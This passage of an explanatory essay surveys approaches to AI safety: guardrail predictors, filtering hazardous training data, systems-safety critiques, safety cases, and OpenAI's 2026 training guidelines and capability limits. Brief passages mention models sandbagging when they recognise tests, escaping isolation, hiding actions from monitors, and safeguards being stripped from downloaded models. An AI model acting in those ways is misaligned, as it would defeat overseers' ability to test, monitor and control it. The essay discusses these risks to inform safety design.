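The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent, a system that takes actions to reach a goal. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings at a waterworks. The Scientist AI assigns 90% probability to a theory under which the change has a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to a theory under which the chance is 5%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%. If the limit is 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the change. A guardrail that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

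The Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals of its own, but other people can give it one. A short program could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to make its user rich and carrying out the answer. Someone could also ask it how to cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system estimate whether an answer is likely to do harm and withhold it if so, but anyone with a copy of the system could remove that check.

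Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. The system could therefore harm the bank without having that as a goal. Preventing this requires controlling how people use and publish its forecasts.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. Its work is still at the research stage, while the leading AI companies compete to sell agents. The guardrail may be the more realistic use, because companies could add it without giving up agents. It would add protection, but the dangerous agent would still exist.

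### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove hazardous material from a model's training data. This is the closest equivalent in AI to Kletz's advice about chemical plants, because a model can't provide a fact it never learned and can't work out.

In 2025, Garyk Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of the training data. The model did poorly on tasks involving those viruses, as they intended. But they warned that further training for a particular task might get around this precaution, and other researchers later found that additional training could restore some of the missing ability.

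The results for language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology from the training data and found no loss of unrelated abilities. Their models also withstood much more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards. This matters because people can easily remove such added safeguards from models they download.

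However, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. A model connected to a search engine might look it up. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is specialised and hard to find elsewhere. It would be much less useful against hacking, because programmers repairing software need much of the same knowledge as attackers breaking into it. A more capable model may also infer what the developers left out.

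### Does safety belong to the model at all?

Engineers in the system-safety tradition object that all these proposals concentrate on one component. Roel Dobbe argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, organisations and software. Kroll and colleagues agree. They distinguish between checking that a system matches its specification and checking that it was the right system to build, and argue that neither check usually shows how the parts will behave together in real use.

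For example, Boeing persuaded regulators that a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX was safe partly by pointing out that it had worked well on a military tanker. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software mistakes, but there the mistake only blew fuses, because separate circuits kept the beam from firing in a dangerous state. The makers removed those circuits from the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. Testing the software alone would not have shown which machine could give a fatal overdose.

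This criticism is not an argument for correcting harms one at a time. Kroll and colleagues write that the best option is to design a system so that "points of hazard do not exist", and complain that AI developers pay too little attention to this. They want the inherently safe design to include the organisation and equipment around the model. For example, a hospital could let an AI recommend doses but use a pump that physically can't deliver a fatal one.

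Sometimes removing a hazard would also remove the benefit. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, needed a very strong electron beam to produce X-rays, so its makers could only add safeguards around the beam. General-purpose AI may present the same difficulty if customers are paying for its ability to find flaws in software, which attackers could also use.

Taking a wider view of safety also makes it harder to prove. A developer can hold a model fixed while a verifier studies it, but the surrounding organisation changes whenever someone connects a new tool or a manager cuts the inspection budget. If people can download the model, the system to be verified includes everyone who has a copy. Dobbe's and Kroll's methods are better suited to a hospital or an airline, where someone is in charge of the whole system, than to a technology that anyone can alter. For such a technology, their methods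 lead towards Nielsen's argument for protecting the world outside the system.

### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

A safety case falls between proof and trial and error. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The operator must make the argument and can support it with proofs, tests, design features and operating rules.

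In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the main arguments that AI developers could use.

- **Inability.** The system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even if it tried.
- **Control.** It might be able to, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** It could cause the outcome despite the restrictions, but it would behave as its developers intend.
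- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

An inability argument is the simplest because it doesn't depend on the system's intentions or on anyone noticing an alarm. To make one about cyberattacks, a developer would list the ways the model could contribute to a serious attack, choose tasks no harder than the steps an attack would require, and show that the model fails them even with good tools and expert help. A model that fails these tasks presumably can't carry out the actual steps either.

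But this argument can quickly stop holding as models improve. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and evaluators let a model attempt the whole attack 50 times.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 11% | 5 |
| 95% | 60% | 30 |

A model that completes each step of a ten-step task half the time would probably fail all 50 tests. Its successor might complete each step 80% of the time and succeed in about five tests. The weaker model's failures are also less reassuring than they look, because someone who could run it 1,000 times would have about a 62% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

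Better tools or further training can give a model abilities it didn't show in testing, and a model that recognises a test might perform badly on purpose. Developers therefore have to leave a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. Since the July break-in, OpenAI can't plausibly argue that the models involved are unable to break into real companies.

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause large-scale harm, it has to rely on control or trustworthiness. In engineering terms, it moves from inherent safety to added protection just as the hazard grows. It could instead stop at the last model for which the inability argument works, but a company that did so alone would probably lose customers to its competitors.

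People can also prepare a safety case without seriously examining whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was full of errors, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

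### OpenAI's guidelines and what followed

On 28 September 2026, after the incidents of that summer, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

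The technical measures fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples from OpenAI's guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company or its customers use finished models.

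The rules for managers address the problem that the Nimrod review found. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI also says that developers should publish their findings after investigating a serious incident.

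These are sensible controls, but everybody with a veto works for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have one too. He also wants developers to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stop it, so that they can learn from it as airlines learn from near misses. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully adopted them, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

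By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own procedures. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on restricting what models could reach. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape to find weaknesses. It also monitors models in most settings, because the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone wasn't enough.

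Cutting a model's outside connection removes one route to harm during training, but the main argument for safety is still that the model can be controlled. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. But a model skilled enough to find a hole in its isolation may also be able to hide its actions from a monitor.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

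For the first limit, OpenAI would mainly consider whether people can still monitor the model, since it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. It would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

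Kletz could calculate how far the gas from a full tank would spread and choose a smaller tank. Nobody can yet calculate how much harm a given perplexity score would allow, so a limit based on perplexity might be far too loose or stricter than necessary.
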